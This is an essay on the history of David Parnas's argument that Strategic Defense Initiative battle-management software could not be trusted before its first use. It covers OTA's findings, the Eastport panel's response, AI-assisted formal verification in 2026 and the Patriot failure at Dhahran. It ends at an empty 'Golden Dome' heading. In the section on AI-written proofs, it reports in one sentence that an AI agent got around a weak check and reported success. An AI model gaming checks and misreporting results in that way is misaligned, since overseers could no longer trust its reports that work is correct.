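# The objection that Strategic Defense Initiative battle-management software could not be trusted

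## The missile defence programme and the computer scientists who objected

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a United States research programme into defences against nuclear ballistic missiles. President Ronald Reagan announced it in March 1983, critics nicknamed it Star Wars, and the Clinton administration ended it in 1993. Many scientists opposed it, for different reasons. In *Speaking as scientists*, the historian Rebecca Slayton compares the responses to Reagan of physicists, who treated the defence as a set of simple systems under physical laws, and computing professionals, who saw a very complex system that people would somehow have to produce. David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military programs, made the best-known objection from computing. He resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel in June 1985, arguing that nobody could ever have good grounds to trust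 the software that would run the battle.

### From a speech to a research programme

In a televised address on 23 March 1983 (*Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*), Reagan called on the scientists who had produced nuclear weapons to find the means of "rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete". That night he ordered only an effort to define a long-term research and development programme, and he warned that the task might not be finished by the end of the century.

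A few months later the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, asked James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, to work out a plan. The Fletcher study took three months, and in 1984 the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the research. Gerold Yonas, who led the study's section on beam weapons and then became SDI's chief scientist, recalls in *Sword of Heat* telling Vice President George Bush in 1985 that the programme was long-term research with no clear path to deployment. He told the Secretary of State the same a year later. In a January 1985 pamphlet, the White House similarly said that research would give a future president and Congress the knowledge to decide, in the early 1990s, whether to develop and deploy a defence. Slayton writes in *Discursive Choices* that Reagan's vision led to "not a working weapons system" but a much enlarged research effort.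 In the summer of 1985 SDIO hoped to spend $33 billion over six years, Charles Mohr (1985) reported in the New York Times story *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*.

The goal also shifted. Parnas addressed his essays to the goal in Reagan's speech. The Eastport Study Group, the panel he had left, described a different one in *Summer Study 1985* (1985), its report to SDIO. The panel did not expect the first deployments to be nearly perfect, but it expected them to stop enough warheads to leave Soviet planners unsure whether an attack would succeed. How much trust the software would need depends partly on which goal the system is meant to meet.

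### One missile, from launch to re-entry

An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to reach its target, and the designers of SDI wanted a chance to hit it at every stage of the flight. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, went through the stages function by function in *SDI* (1988) and gave a hypothetical example of what the computers would do at each. The durations below come from the Eastport Study Group.

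The boost phase comes first and lasts only several minutes. Satellites can find the missile easily because its engines give off an enormous amount of energy with a distinctive signature. The missile is also still a large, fragile target with every warhead on board. Within those minutes the software must tell rising missiles from the stationary background and from clouds. It must start a record of each missile's path, called a track file, and match the sightings of different satellites so that it does not count one missile twice. It must also count the launches, identify the types of missile, estimate whether an attack is under way, find the orbiting interceptors that are in range and assign them to targets. In OTA's example, the computers order interceptors 7888 and 7930 to attack booster 754. The example also includes a rule that if three or more missiles go up within a minute, the computers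 order the interceptors to launch when the fourth is detected.

Then the engines burn out and the bright plume disappears. A carrier called a bus separates from the rocket with about ten warheads and sends each onto a slightly different path. A bus built to get past a defence would also release decoys. The software, which had one track file for the missile, now has to open one for each new object, starting from the last projected track of the bus. It might try to tell warheads from decoys by how far the bus recoils as each one leaves.

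The midcourse phase is the coast through space, which lasts 20 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile. The main job in this phase is to tell the warheads from the decoys. OTA's analysts thought a full attack might include hundreds of thousands of decoys or more. Objects also pass from one sensor's view to another's, and each time the software has to match the new sighting to the old file. An interceptor travelling at 8 kilometres a second needs 250 seconds to cover 2,000 kilometres, and in that time the warhead moves 1,750 kilometres. The software must therefore predict where the warhead will be, fire at that point and keep sending corrections while the interceptor flies.

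The terminal phase may last as little as 40 seconds. The atmosphere separates light decoys from heavy warheads. The software must match the tracks it received from space with what ground radars detect, pick out the warheads that a ground-based rocket can still reach, and guide the rocket to them. Poor performance in the boost or midcourse phase could overload this last line of defence, which faces every warhead that got through. For a missile launched from a submarine, the midcourse phase may be very short or missing, which leaves less time for the whole defence.

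Throughout, the system would also have to defend its own satellites and reorganise itself to compensate for any losses. The designs of the time left only four decisions to people: putting the system on alert, releasing the weapons, switching to a backup for one of the computing methods, and choosing among prepared tactics for the terminal phase.

### Why battle management was the hard part

Much of this work belonged to what SDI's planners called battle management, which meant combining the sensor data, picking targets, assigning weapons and coordinating the whole defence during the attack. Individual sensors and weapons would have their own programs, and if the software in one kind of sensor failed, other parts of the system might make up for it. But OTA's analysts concluded that nothing could compensate for a catastrophic failure of the battle-management software. Planners also looked to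 this software to cover for failures elsewhere, since programs are easier to change than machinery.

The computer scientists who objected worried less about computing power than about software, which had progressed far more slowly. Processors were improving so quickly that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) expected fast enough ones within ten years, though engineers might still have to harden them against radiation.

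The Fletcher study had already made this point in 1983. The first conclusion of its volume on battle management, communications and data processing, which OTA reprints, was that specifying, writing, testing and maintaining the software would be a task that "far exceeds in complexity and difficulty any that has yet been accomplished", in civil or military work. For comparison, the combat software of the Navy's AEGIS ships, one of the big military programs of the day, had about 2 million instructions. In 1985 the Eastport Study Group called battle management, together with command, control and communication, the "paramount strategic defense problem". SDIO officials agreed, and in the memorandum they attached to the report they described it as potentially the "long pole in the tent", the part of a project that is likely to hold up everything else.

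### Correct, reliable, trustworthy

The dispute that followed depended on distinctions between a few words that people often use interchangeably. Programmers work from a specification, a written statement of what a program must do. Software is *correct* if it does exactly what its specification says. This standard is demanding but limited, because a correct program can still miss the warheads if the people who wrote the specification forgot a kind of decoy.

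*Reliability* concerns how often a system performs its function over a stated period under stated conditions. Engineers commonly measure it by the mean time between failures, which is the time they observe the system divided by the number of failures. This measure works well for a light bulb or a car, but it treats all failures alike, and in a missile defence some failures would matter far more than others.

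*Trustworthiness* concerns only the worst failures. OTA defined it as confidence that the probability of a catastrophic flaw is acceptably low, a definition its analysts borrowed from a 1986 lecture by Parnas. In principle, one could attach a number to it, such as a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 that an unacceptable flaw remains after testing. The analysts defined *catastrophic failure* as a fall in performance to 10 percent or less of what was expected. A defence designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. They admitted that the 10 percent figure was arbitrary and meant it to illustrate a worst case.

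Word processors, one of OTA's examples, show how much these ideas can differ. Suppose one command in a word processor sometimes inserts meaningless text into the document. The program contains an error, but its users soon learn to avoid that command. Another word processor may contain fewer errors and even fail less often, but if it occasionally loses the whole document, without warning and with no backup copy, nobody would want to write a book on it. Supporters and critics of SDI both accepted that software as large as the system needed would contain errors. They disagreed about whether anyone could know in advance that the software was free of catastrophic ones.

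### The resignation

Jon Jacky raised the problem in public before Parnas did. The *Atlantic* published his article "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute" in June 1985, before Parnas resigned. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, an online collection of his writings from those years, Jacky says he believes it was the first article in a popular publication to explain that software would be a serious problem for SDI.

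Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of a mailing list that researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory started in 1981 because they feared a computer-aided nuclear war. It took its name in 1982 and registered as a non-profit in early 1983. According to Finn and DuPont's *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (2020), CPSR's early members based their arguments mainly on the technical limits of computers. They later circulated Parnas's essays and counted him an ally, although he did not share all of their objections to computing in nuclear weapons research.

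Parnas's record of military work set him apart. Parnas (1987), in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, an interview with Peace Magazine, said his first professional work on a military project was in 1971, when he reviewed a new computer design for the Navy. He found it "incredibly inept" and joined scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory in a several-year effort to stop it. He became a part-time employee of the laboratory, and in 1978 he began a project to rewrite the navigation and weapon-delivery software of the A-7 fighter jet. By 1985 he was a professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, an American citizen with secret clearances, and still a consultant to the Navy. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, pointed out that, unlike many academic critics of SDI, he had not objected to defence work in the past.

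In May 1985 SDIO asked Parnas to join its Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management. The panel was to work out what computing and communications the battle would need and recommend a research programme. Mohr reported that it had nine scientists, each paid $1,000 a day. The Los Angeles Times counted ten, but the panel's final report lists eight members, not including Parnas, which fits Mohr's figure. Another member, Richard Lipton of Princeton, had been Parnas's doctoral student.

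Parnas went to the first meeting and then spent two weeks writing position papers to organise his thoughts. On 28 June he sent his resignation to Commander James Offutt, SDIO's deputy director for battle management, and enclosed the papers as eight short essays totalling 17 pages. They discussed why software is unreliable, why SDI's would be worse, why no available or promised programming method would solve the problem, and how the military funds research.

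The New York Times carried the story on 12 July. Offutt told Mohr that SDI was a research programme and that SDIO had asked Parnas and the others to look for new methods. Two days later the Los Angeles Times, in *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, called Parnas's resignation the first known case of a scientist quitting after SDIO had hired him. Parnas told the paper he was willing to stake his professional reputation on his judgement. Other panel members found that judgement less convincing. Charles Seitz, a computer scientist at Caltech, said he was not convinced that the software was either feasible or infeasible.

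The essays reached a wider scientific readership that autumn, when *American Scientist* printed them in full. *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, reprinted them in December. The rest of the panel continued its work and delivered its report the same month.

By then the argument had reached Congress. Michael Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* that Parnas testified on 3 December before a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, alongside two men who disputed his case. They were Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president of Bell Laboratories, and Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California, a member of the panel that Parnas had left. Congress also asked OTA to study SDI, including the feasibility of its software. The study's advisory panel included Parnas, Seitz and Yonas.

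## Why Parnas held that the software could not be trusted before its first use

Parnas wrote his eight essays for readers who were not programmers. Seven of them concern the software, and in the last he answered the suggestion that SDIO deserved its money even if no defence ever came of it. His case against trusting the battle-management software has four premises:

1. Large programs contain errors that even the best programmers cannot avoid.
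2. People come to trust such programs by testing them under realistic conditions, using them and repairing what goes wrong.
3. Nobody could test a missile defence realistically before a nuclear attack, and nobody could repair its programs during one.
4. The attacker would choose the targets and decoys, and would damage the system in ways its designers could not predict.

It follows that nobody could have good grounds for confidence in the software before its first use, which would probably also be its last.

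Parnas argued that no one could know before the software's first use that it would work, though it might. He put this most exactly at the end of his second essay, where he wrote that we would "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He went further elsewhere, introducing the essays as an explanation of why many computer scientists believed that such systems "cannot be built". In the fourth essay, on the limits of software engineering, he wrote that he could not build the system himself even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect twenty years of research to change this.

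The four premises make it likely that serious errors would remain and that nobody could rule them out. They do not prove that the software would fail, because such a program could still happen to work. But a government would have to decide before the battle whether to rely on the defence, and the weaker conclusion is damaging enough to the case for doing so.

### Why large programs contain errors

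Parnas began by distinguishing programs from most other things engineers build. A bridge or an amplifier behaves continuously, so a small change in input causes a small change in output. Engineers who keep the parts within their normal range can use mathematics to rule out surprises. A program moves between separate states, and a single different digit can send it down another path. A small slip in the program's text can matter just as much. Alan Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* describes a program that predicted how well nuclear reactors would survive earthquakes. One part added a set of numbers with their signs when it should have ignored the signs. Five reactors shut down after the error was discovered in 1979.

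Testing every case is impractical even for tiny programs. OTA took an example from John Shore, a member of its advisory panel, who considered the program that adds two numbers in an eight-digit calculator. Each number can take about 2 × 10⁸ values, from −99,999,999 to 99,999,999, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁶ pairs. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so testing every pair at one test a second would take some 1.3 billion years. At a million tests a second, it would still take almost 1,300 years.

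People trust calculators because an adding circuit can treat a sum one column at a time. Leaving signs aside, each column involves two digits and a carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. Engineers can test all 200 and then use copies of the same circuit for every column. Parnas thought this repetition was why computer hardware was so much more dependable than software. Programs seldom repeat themselves in this way, and they have vastly more states. Good programmers divide a program into small parts that they can analyse completely, but the parts then interact in ways the programmers did not expect.

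Even well-tested programs go into service with many errors. In a letter to Congress that OTA quotes, designers of telephone switching systems at AT&T Bell Laboratories said that their software had about one error per thousand lines when it first went into the network. At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would enter service with about 10,000 errors. Parnas considered such counts a diversion because most errors do little harm. He wanted to know whether anyone could be sure of having found the last serious error.

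### How programs earn trust

"Software systems become trustworthy after real use, not before," Parnas wrote in a 1987 letter to a computing journal. The telephone designers' experience supports him. They told Congress that new equipment rarely performed reliably when it first joined the network, despite rigorous tests. The first space shuttle launch is another example. The shuttle had four main computers running the same program and a fifth running a different one as a backup. According to Borning, a correction to an earlier timing error had created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would not synchronise when the crew switched them on. They failed to synchronise 20 minutes before the planned lift-off, and NASA postponed the flight.

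These examples show how people gained confidence in large programs in the 1980s, but they do not prove that there is no other way. OTA also listed sources of confidence that come from looking inside a program, such as a simple design and a disciplined way of working. A mathematical proof could in principle provide assurance before anyone had used the program. The second premise therefore depends on Parnas's case against the alternatives to experience.

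### No rehearsal, no repairs and little time for people

Parnas knew of no large software system that had gone into service without extensive testing under realistic conditions. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software required tests on the ground and then in flights that could approximate battle, and errors still turned up in combat. Programmers fixed these errors in the field. They travelled to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. The war SDI was meant to fight would last only minutes, which would leave no time for such repairs. SDI's supporters replied that simulation and a decentralised design could largely make up for the lack of real-world experience.

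People can also protect a system from its own errors by noticing them. Borning, who worked on the problem with CPSR, describes one such case. At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at the Strategic Air Command near Omaha showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The staff called the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which had no sign of an attack. The screens cleared, but then they showed land-based missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The staff doubted the warning for several reasons and cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds.

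NORAD left the equipment as it was to see whether the fault would recur, and it did three days later. Engineers traced it to a single failed chip. The communication system constantly sent test messages in the same form as a real warning, but with a zero for the number of missiles. The failed chip had replaced the zero with random numbers. The designers had left out standard methods of detecting such errors.

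Three minutes and twelve seconds is a large part of the boost phase. The person who had to release SDI's weapons would have had about as long as the staff in Omaha to notice something odd, and every second of hesitation would have meant fewer shots at the rising missiles.

A missile defence can fail by letting real warheads through or by firing when nobody has attacked. OTA's definition of catastrophic failure covers only the first. OTA treated wrongful firing separately, as a matter of safety, and gave the accidental destruction of a satellite, a space station or a shuttle as examples.

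Evidence about wrongful firing is easier to collect than evidence about whether the defence would stop an attack. Over years on standby, operators would learn how often the system raised false alarms and could repair it after each one, but they would learn very little about how many warheads it could stop. Parnas's argument is therefore strongest against confidence that the defence would stop an attack. Years of peacetime operation would not rule out wrongful firing, though, because the system might behave differently in a crisis. Borning thought the most serious risk of nuclear war came from several things going wrong together, such as an international crisis, alerts on both sides that reinforced each other, and a computer or human error. Designers would also have to balance the risk of wrongful firing against the risk of letting missiles through, because requiring more confirmation before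 firing would make accidents rarer but give rising missiles more time to escape.

### An enemy who sets the problem

Programmers who write software to aim weapons must make assumptions about the targets, and these determine how the program recognises a target, how often it takes a reading and how it filters out noise. Parnas pointed out that the Soviet Union could keep its targets' characteristics secret and change some of them on the day of battle, and he expected "subtle but fatal errors" as a result. The number of objects the enemy sent would also affect how much computing the defence had to do, and enemy attacks would affect how much equipment the defence had left to do it.

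Parnas accepted that engineers had built software that kept working when parts of a system failed. But he had seen this succeed only when the engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear attack.

The enemy's freedom has limits. Gravity determines a warhead's path once the engines stop, and in the atmosphere a light decoy slows down more than a heavy warhead. An attacker has the most freedom during the midcourse phase, when the defence has to rely on how objects look to its sensors. Crews of other weapons also face inventive enemies, but they usually get another battle and a chance to adapt. SDI's programmers could have adapted only in peacetime, and OTA observed that Soviet countermeasures would then partly determine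 how often they had to change the software. Each change would have required new tests.

### The remedies Parnas rejected

Parnas had long recommended methods for better software engineering, above all dividing a program into modules that hide their inner workings from each other. He and his colleagues used these methods in his Navy project to rewrite the software of the A-7 aircraft. The A-7 software was small, with no more than 32,000 instructions according to OTA, yet adapting it to one new missile cost about $8 million. Parnas still believed in the methods, but he concluded that even with sound principles, designers of reliable software need "broad experience with similar systems", and nobody had experience with a system like SDI's.

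In artificial intelligence, Parnas objected mainly to rule-based programming, in which programmers study how experts solve a problem and write down their rules of thumb. He found such rules incomplete and inconsistent. Programmers added a rule whenever they met a case the old ones did not cover, and the resulting program's behaviour was unpredictable. He trusted these programs even less than badly organised conventional ones. People also used "artificial intelligence" for any program that did something once requiring human intelligence, but Parnas thought this broader meaning described a kind of problem and offered no general method for solving it.

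Parnas had heard throughout his career that automatic programming would let a person write the specification and have a computer produce the program. He thought the term had always meant programming in a higher-level language than the ones then in use, so someone would still have to state precisely what the program should do.

Parnas thought the remaining option, mathematical proof, was practical only for programs of up to about 500 lines. He also doubted that people should put much faith in long proofs, since mathematicians make mistakes too. A proof also requires a specification to compare the program with. Frederick Brooks, a software engineer, told the Senate that SDI's software could be built, but he held a similar view of proof. In an article that OTA quotes, he wrote that only a few substantial programs had ever been verified, and that the hardest part of the work was arriving at a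 complete and consistent specification.

### What AI-written programs and proofs have changed

The limits that Parnas saw in proof and in artificial intelligence no longer apply. Today's leading AI models learn from data rather than depending on rules that programmers collect from experts, and they write both programs and proofs. A few large verified programs existed before these models, such as the CompCert compiler. But people had to write the proofs by hand, so verified software was still "the exception rather than the rule" according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), though that changed quickly during 2026.

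*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how researchers at MIT used AI agents to help verify xv6, a small operating system kernel, which is the core program that runs all the others on a computer. The kernel has 6,657 lines, more than 13 times Parnas's limit. The proof covers several processors working at once and a power failure at any moment. Parnas had warned in 1985 that when several computers work at once, events can happen in so many different orders that only extensive testing could begin to sort them out. The MIT project took 102 days, produced about 1.6 million lines of computer-checked proof, and found 11 errors in the kernel.

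Other teams have verified widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found errors that people had missed for years. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google used AI agents to prove that the code behind the Signal messaging protocol has key security properties. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof.

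Parnas's doubt about proofs is also much weaker now, because computers check them. The checkers are programs too, and in 2026 AI agents found flaws in the core checker of Lean, a widely used proof system. Leonardo de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that users can now recheck a proof with several separate checkers. Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under close human supervision.

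### Whether the problem of specification survives

On 5 October 1960, NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent. A radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon. Borning argued that a proof that the system met its specification would not have prevented the alarm, because nobody had thought of the moon when writing the specification. He suggested replacing the term "proof of correctness" with "proof of relative consistency", because such a proof compares one formal description with another.

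Recent experience supports Parnas's view. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents both wrote and verified. Some defects survived the proofs. One encoder, for example, worked for only one set of parameters. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. The proofs about Signal rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves, and an error in those lines could make a valid proof irrelevant. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Alperen Keles (2026) therefore wants people to stop talking about "formally verified software" and to name the proved properties instead.

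The choice of which property to prove would matter a great deal in a missile defence. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a few permitted error messages, but not that it will print anything. A similar theorem about a missile defence could rule out certain wrongful shots without showing that the defence would ever fire.

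AI can help people find rules they forgot to write down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways to use language models to find violations of a program's unwritten rules, and the simplest worked best. Such rules concern how the software should work, but the appearance of a secret Soviet decoy is a fact about the outside world that a model could only guess at.

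With today's methods, a team might prove that battle-management software never assigns an interceptor to a satellite on a protected list, or that it meets its deadlines for up to a stated number of targets. Each proof would rule out a class of errors without a battle, so people could trust the software in that respect without first using and repairing it. But the team would still have to decide how many targets to plan for and what kinds of decoy to expect, and the attacker could send more targets or different decoys.

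## Whether design, simulation and partial tests could supply the missing trust

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas left, accepted much of his case. It agreed that software of this size would inevitably contain errors, and it told SDIO not to expect artificial intelligence, automatic programming or proof to be enough by themselves. But its members thought SDIO could choose a design for the whole defence that kept the software simple and let engineers test it in pieces. They considered this choice far more important than any programming method.

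### Battle groups in place of one central system

Ten contractors had already studied possible designs for SDIO, and the panel judged most of the proposals it saw infeasible. The contractors had begun with the sensors and weapons and treated the software as an addition that would make up less than 5 percent of the total cost. They had also closely followed a model in the Fletcher study, although the study had warned that it was not a design manual. In that model, every sensor and weapon had all the information relevant to its work, including a shared file of every object in flight. The panel thought such a system would need excessively sophisticated software that nobody could test adequately.

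The panel proposed a hierarchy similar to a military chain of command. Satellites within a few hundred kilometres of each other would form a battle group and exchange detailed measurements perhaps every 10 milliseconds. The group would send only a summary upwards, about once a second, and human commanders would still decide whether to release the weapons. The panel thought this would work because a weapon has no immediate use for details of events beyond its reach.

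The panel ran preliminary simulations of the boost phase in which each weapon platform chose its own targets from local sensor data. The defence needed about 20 percent more shots to destroy the same number of missiles as with coordination, because several platforms might shoot at one missile while another escaped. The panel thought it better for SDIO to buy more weapons than to depend on software that was too complex to write. OTA later noted that the analysis behind the 20 percent figure was not available.

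The 20 percent applies only to the boost phase. In midcourse, the panel still wanted the defence to coordinate over large areas, so that no part of the country would face too many warheads in the final phase. It conceded that engineers could not easily test this coordination directly and would have to rely on simulations. Testing small groups would therefore reveal least about midcourse, when the defence would face the most objects and decoys.

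OTA also noted that looser coordination can shift complexity rather than reduce it. If battle managers do not share their tracks, each has to follow more objects and may have to distinguish warheads from decoys on its own. Sharing even a little track data takes nearly the same communication procedures as sharing a lot. But OTA's description of SDIO's proposed first phase gives the panel some support, because the satellites carrying interceptors would be so far apart that each could usually fire at a missile within its range without duplicating another's shot.

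### From 16 hits in 20 tests to a whole battle

The panel compared the defence to the country's own nuclear missiles. Nobody can test a full-scale nuclear strike either, but planners trust the missiles because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. If 16 of 20 missiles hit their targets in tests, planners can expect roughly the same proportion of hits in an attack. The panel wanted battle groups to be independent in the same way, so that engineers could test each one and infer that the whole defence would work.

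The risk of catastrophic failure depends heavily on whether interceptors fail independently. In an invented example, 1,000 interceptors each have an 80 percent chance of hitting their target. If they fail independently, they will hit about 800 targets on average, and almost certainly between 760 and 840. The chance of a catastrophic failure, defined here as 80 hits or fewer, is negligible.

Now suppose that all 1,000 interceptors run the same program, which has a fault that appears only when very many targets are in view at once. If a real attack has a 10 percent chance of triggering the fault and making every interceptor miss, the average number of hits falls only from 800 to 720, but there is now a 10 percent chance that the defence stops nothing. Twenty tests against single missiles could not distinguish this force from the first one, because the fault would never appear. Buying another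 1,000 interceptors with the same program would not reduce the risk.

Twenty tests are also a small sample. Even if failures are independent, 16 hits in 20 are consistent with a true hit rate of about 56 to 94 percent, at 95 percent confidence. More tests of single interceptors would narrow that range but would not reveal the shared fault.

The panel knew that copies of a program could share a weakness. It recommended that different companies build different parts of the defence, with different hardware and software. It also asked for research into whether separate programmers tend to make the same mistakes, since shared mistakes would weaken the case for having several teams write the same program. In an experiment that the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification.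 In a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Using several programs can still reduce the risk of a shared fault, but engineers cannot calculate that risk by multiplying the programs' failure rates, because that assumes the failures are independent.

### What simulation could add

Engineers looking for a shared fault would need to observe many battles, not just many shots. To be 95 percent confident that the fault would cause a failure in fewer than one battle in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 battles without a failure, and only simulation could supply that many.

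The Eastport Study Group wanted several simulators, built separately so that engineers could compare their results, and "red teams" to invent attacks. Engineers would also feed simulated data to satellites already in orbit and watch how they responded. The panel thought simulation could largely, but not completely, replace traditional testing if engineers did it "with unprecedented thoroughness and finesse".

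A simulated battle is useful evidence only if it resembles a real one. Engineers usually check a simulation by comparing its predictions with real events. OTA could not see how anyone would do this for a mass launch, for the effects of many nuclear explosions on the sensors, or for the enemy's choice of countermeasures. If 3,000 simulated battles all contain the same wrong assumption about Soviet decoys, their agreement does not show whether the software can recognise the real ones.

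### Parnas's answer and Brooks's testimony

Two members of the panel, Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz, debated Parnas at MIT in October 1985, before they had finished their report. The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum joined Parnas in arguing against SDI.

Parnas replied to the finished report in a 1987 article for the computing magazine *Abacus*. He thought the panel's inference from parts to the whole needed three assumptions:

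- A battle station could do its basic work without data from other satellites.
- The software for one station would be a small enough project to avoid the usual difficulties.
- Stations would affect each other only through the messages they exchanged.

He rejected all three. Stations would need each other's data to track objects accurately and pick out the warheads, and each station's software would have to do most of what the whole system did. The stations would also affect each other through the battle, since destroying one warhead might create noise that hid others from a neighbouring station, and one station's failure might overload the rest with extra targets.

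This last point weakens the panel's argument most, because designers cannot remove such interactions by cutting communication links. The panel itself had warned that complex computer systems may seem to work perfectly under light loads but fail under heavier ones. Tests with several groups and many targets would help, but they would no longer be small.

Frederick Brooks was more optimistic about building the software, telling a Senate subcommittee that he saw "no reason why we could not build" what SDI required with the software engineering of the day. But he had advised developers to plan on throwing away their first version of a large system, because they would end up doing so anyway. The panel quoted this advice and recommended building several prototypes. SDIO could discard prototypes in peacetime, but would have no chance to replace the first version used in a nuclear war. Brooks's testimony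 is also compatible with Parnas's more careful conclusion, since engineers might build the software successfully and still have no way of knowing that they had.

### What Congress's analysts found

Congress ordered OTA's study in the funding law for fiscal year 1986 and added software to its scope in the accompanying conference report. Parnas and Seitz were advisers, but OTA took sole responsibility for the conclusions. OTA delivered a classified report in August 1987 and published a public version in May 1988, which omitted three chapters on countermeasures and survivability that the Defense Department would not release.

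The analysts identified seven reasons why people trust some large software systems. Five can be observed from outside: long and heavy use, a predictable environment, minor consequences of failure, stable requirements, and earlier systems that engineers understand well. The other two are a simple design and a disciplined development process.

They applied this list to the telephone network, which Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories had told the Senate was the system most applicable to SDI. The network had all seven characteristics. SDI lacked the first five, and nobody could judge the other two without a design. Telephone engineers could reroute calls around a broken switching centre while they repaired it, and most people who tried to cheat the network still wanted it to work. Buchsbaum's comparison showed that people could build and run very large systems, but not that they could trust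 one before using it.

OTA's main conclusion on software, Finding 7, was that there would be a "significant probability" of a catastrophic failure the first time the defence fought a real war. The analysts defined this as a probability "large enough to take seriously" and gave no number. Even the 10 percent risk in the illustration above would fit that wording, so the finding is weaker than the prediction in some press reports that the defence would probably fail. OTA also thought the software might never pass its more realistic peacetime tests, because each round of repairs could introduce new errors.

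SDIO officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They added that the military had deployed other systems without testing them completely, such as the Minuteman missile and the Navy's AEGIS ship defence. Minuteman is a weak precedent because each missile flies on its own. AEGIS is closer because its computers coordinate a defence against several targets. The Navy evaluated AEGIS on the USS *Ticonderoga* by firing 20 target missiles, some at the same time. The trials revealed several software errors, which cost about $450,000 to fix. AEGIS therefore supports SDIO's claim that the military deploys systems before testing them completely, but it also shows that firing at real targets can expose errors that earlier testing missed.

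SDIO had put much more money into simulation than into making software tolerate faults. By mid-1987 it had spent or committed $276 million for battle management. OTA counted about $78 million of that for simulations and the technology to run them, $3.1 million for fault tolerance, and $2.5 million for new methods of software engineering.

The analysts did describe one reason a government might reasonably accept the uncertainty. If the defence passed every peacetime test, Soviet planners could not be certain that it would fail, and their doubts might help deter an attack. This is a good reply to Parnas if the defence only has to complicate a Soviet attack and the United States keeps its own missiles, but a poor one if the defence is supposed to make nuclear weapons obsolete. OTA thought the United States would not want to base a major change in nuclear strategy on a system it had little confidence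 in.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

The United States never deployed SDI, so no later event can settle whether its software would have worked. Other missile defences can show how testing can miss errors and what happens when the enemy or the conditions differ from what the designers expected.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, investigated. Its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), explains that the Army had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles, and expected it to run for only a few hours in one place. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

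Its computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and rounding made the computed time too short by about one part in a million. After 100 hours the error was about a third of a second. The computer used the time to predict where the radar should look next for the missile. The predicted position was off by 55 metres after 8 hours, by 137 metres after about 20 hours, when the radar would lose the target, and by 687 metres after 100 hours.

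Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* explains why rounding errors in the Patriot's tracking software did not cancel out. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so rounding alone should have been harmless, because the errors in the two times would be nearly equal. But when programmers adapted the software to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate way of converting the time and did not use it everywhere it was needed. As a result, the program subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

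The Army had learned of the error two weeks earlier, on 11 February, from data that the Israelis had recorded on their Patriots. American commanders had not attached data recorders to theirs because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down. Army officials assumed that other users did not run the system for as long as the Israelis did. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on the 21st they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

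Much of this fits Parnas's argument. The war brought conditions the designers had not planned for, users discovered the fault, and the repair took days. Any Patriot running the same software for the same time would also have developed the same error. But a simple endurance test in peacetime would have found the fault, and the Army ran one afterwards. SDI's satellites would have operated for years before a battle, so this fault would probably have been discovered by then. The failure is therefore better evidence that testers overlook conditions than that they cannot reproduce them.

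Such oversights were common in the military software of the time. GAO's wider review, *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems*, found that testers had used inaccurate models and left out tests of whole systems. The Eastport group's plan depended on the Pentagon doing both modeling and whole-system testing unusually well.

### Golden Dome

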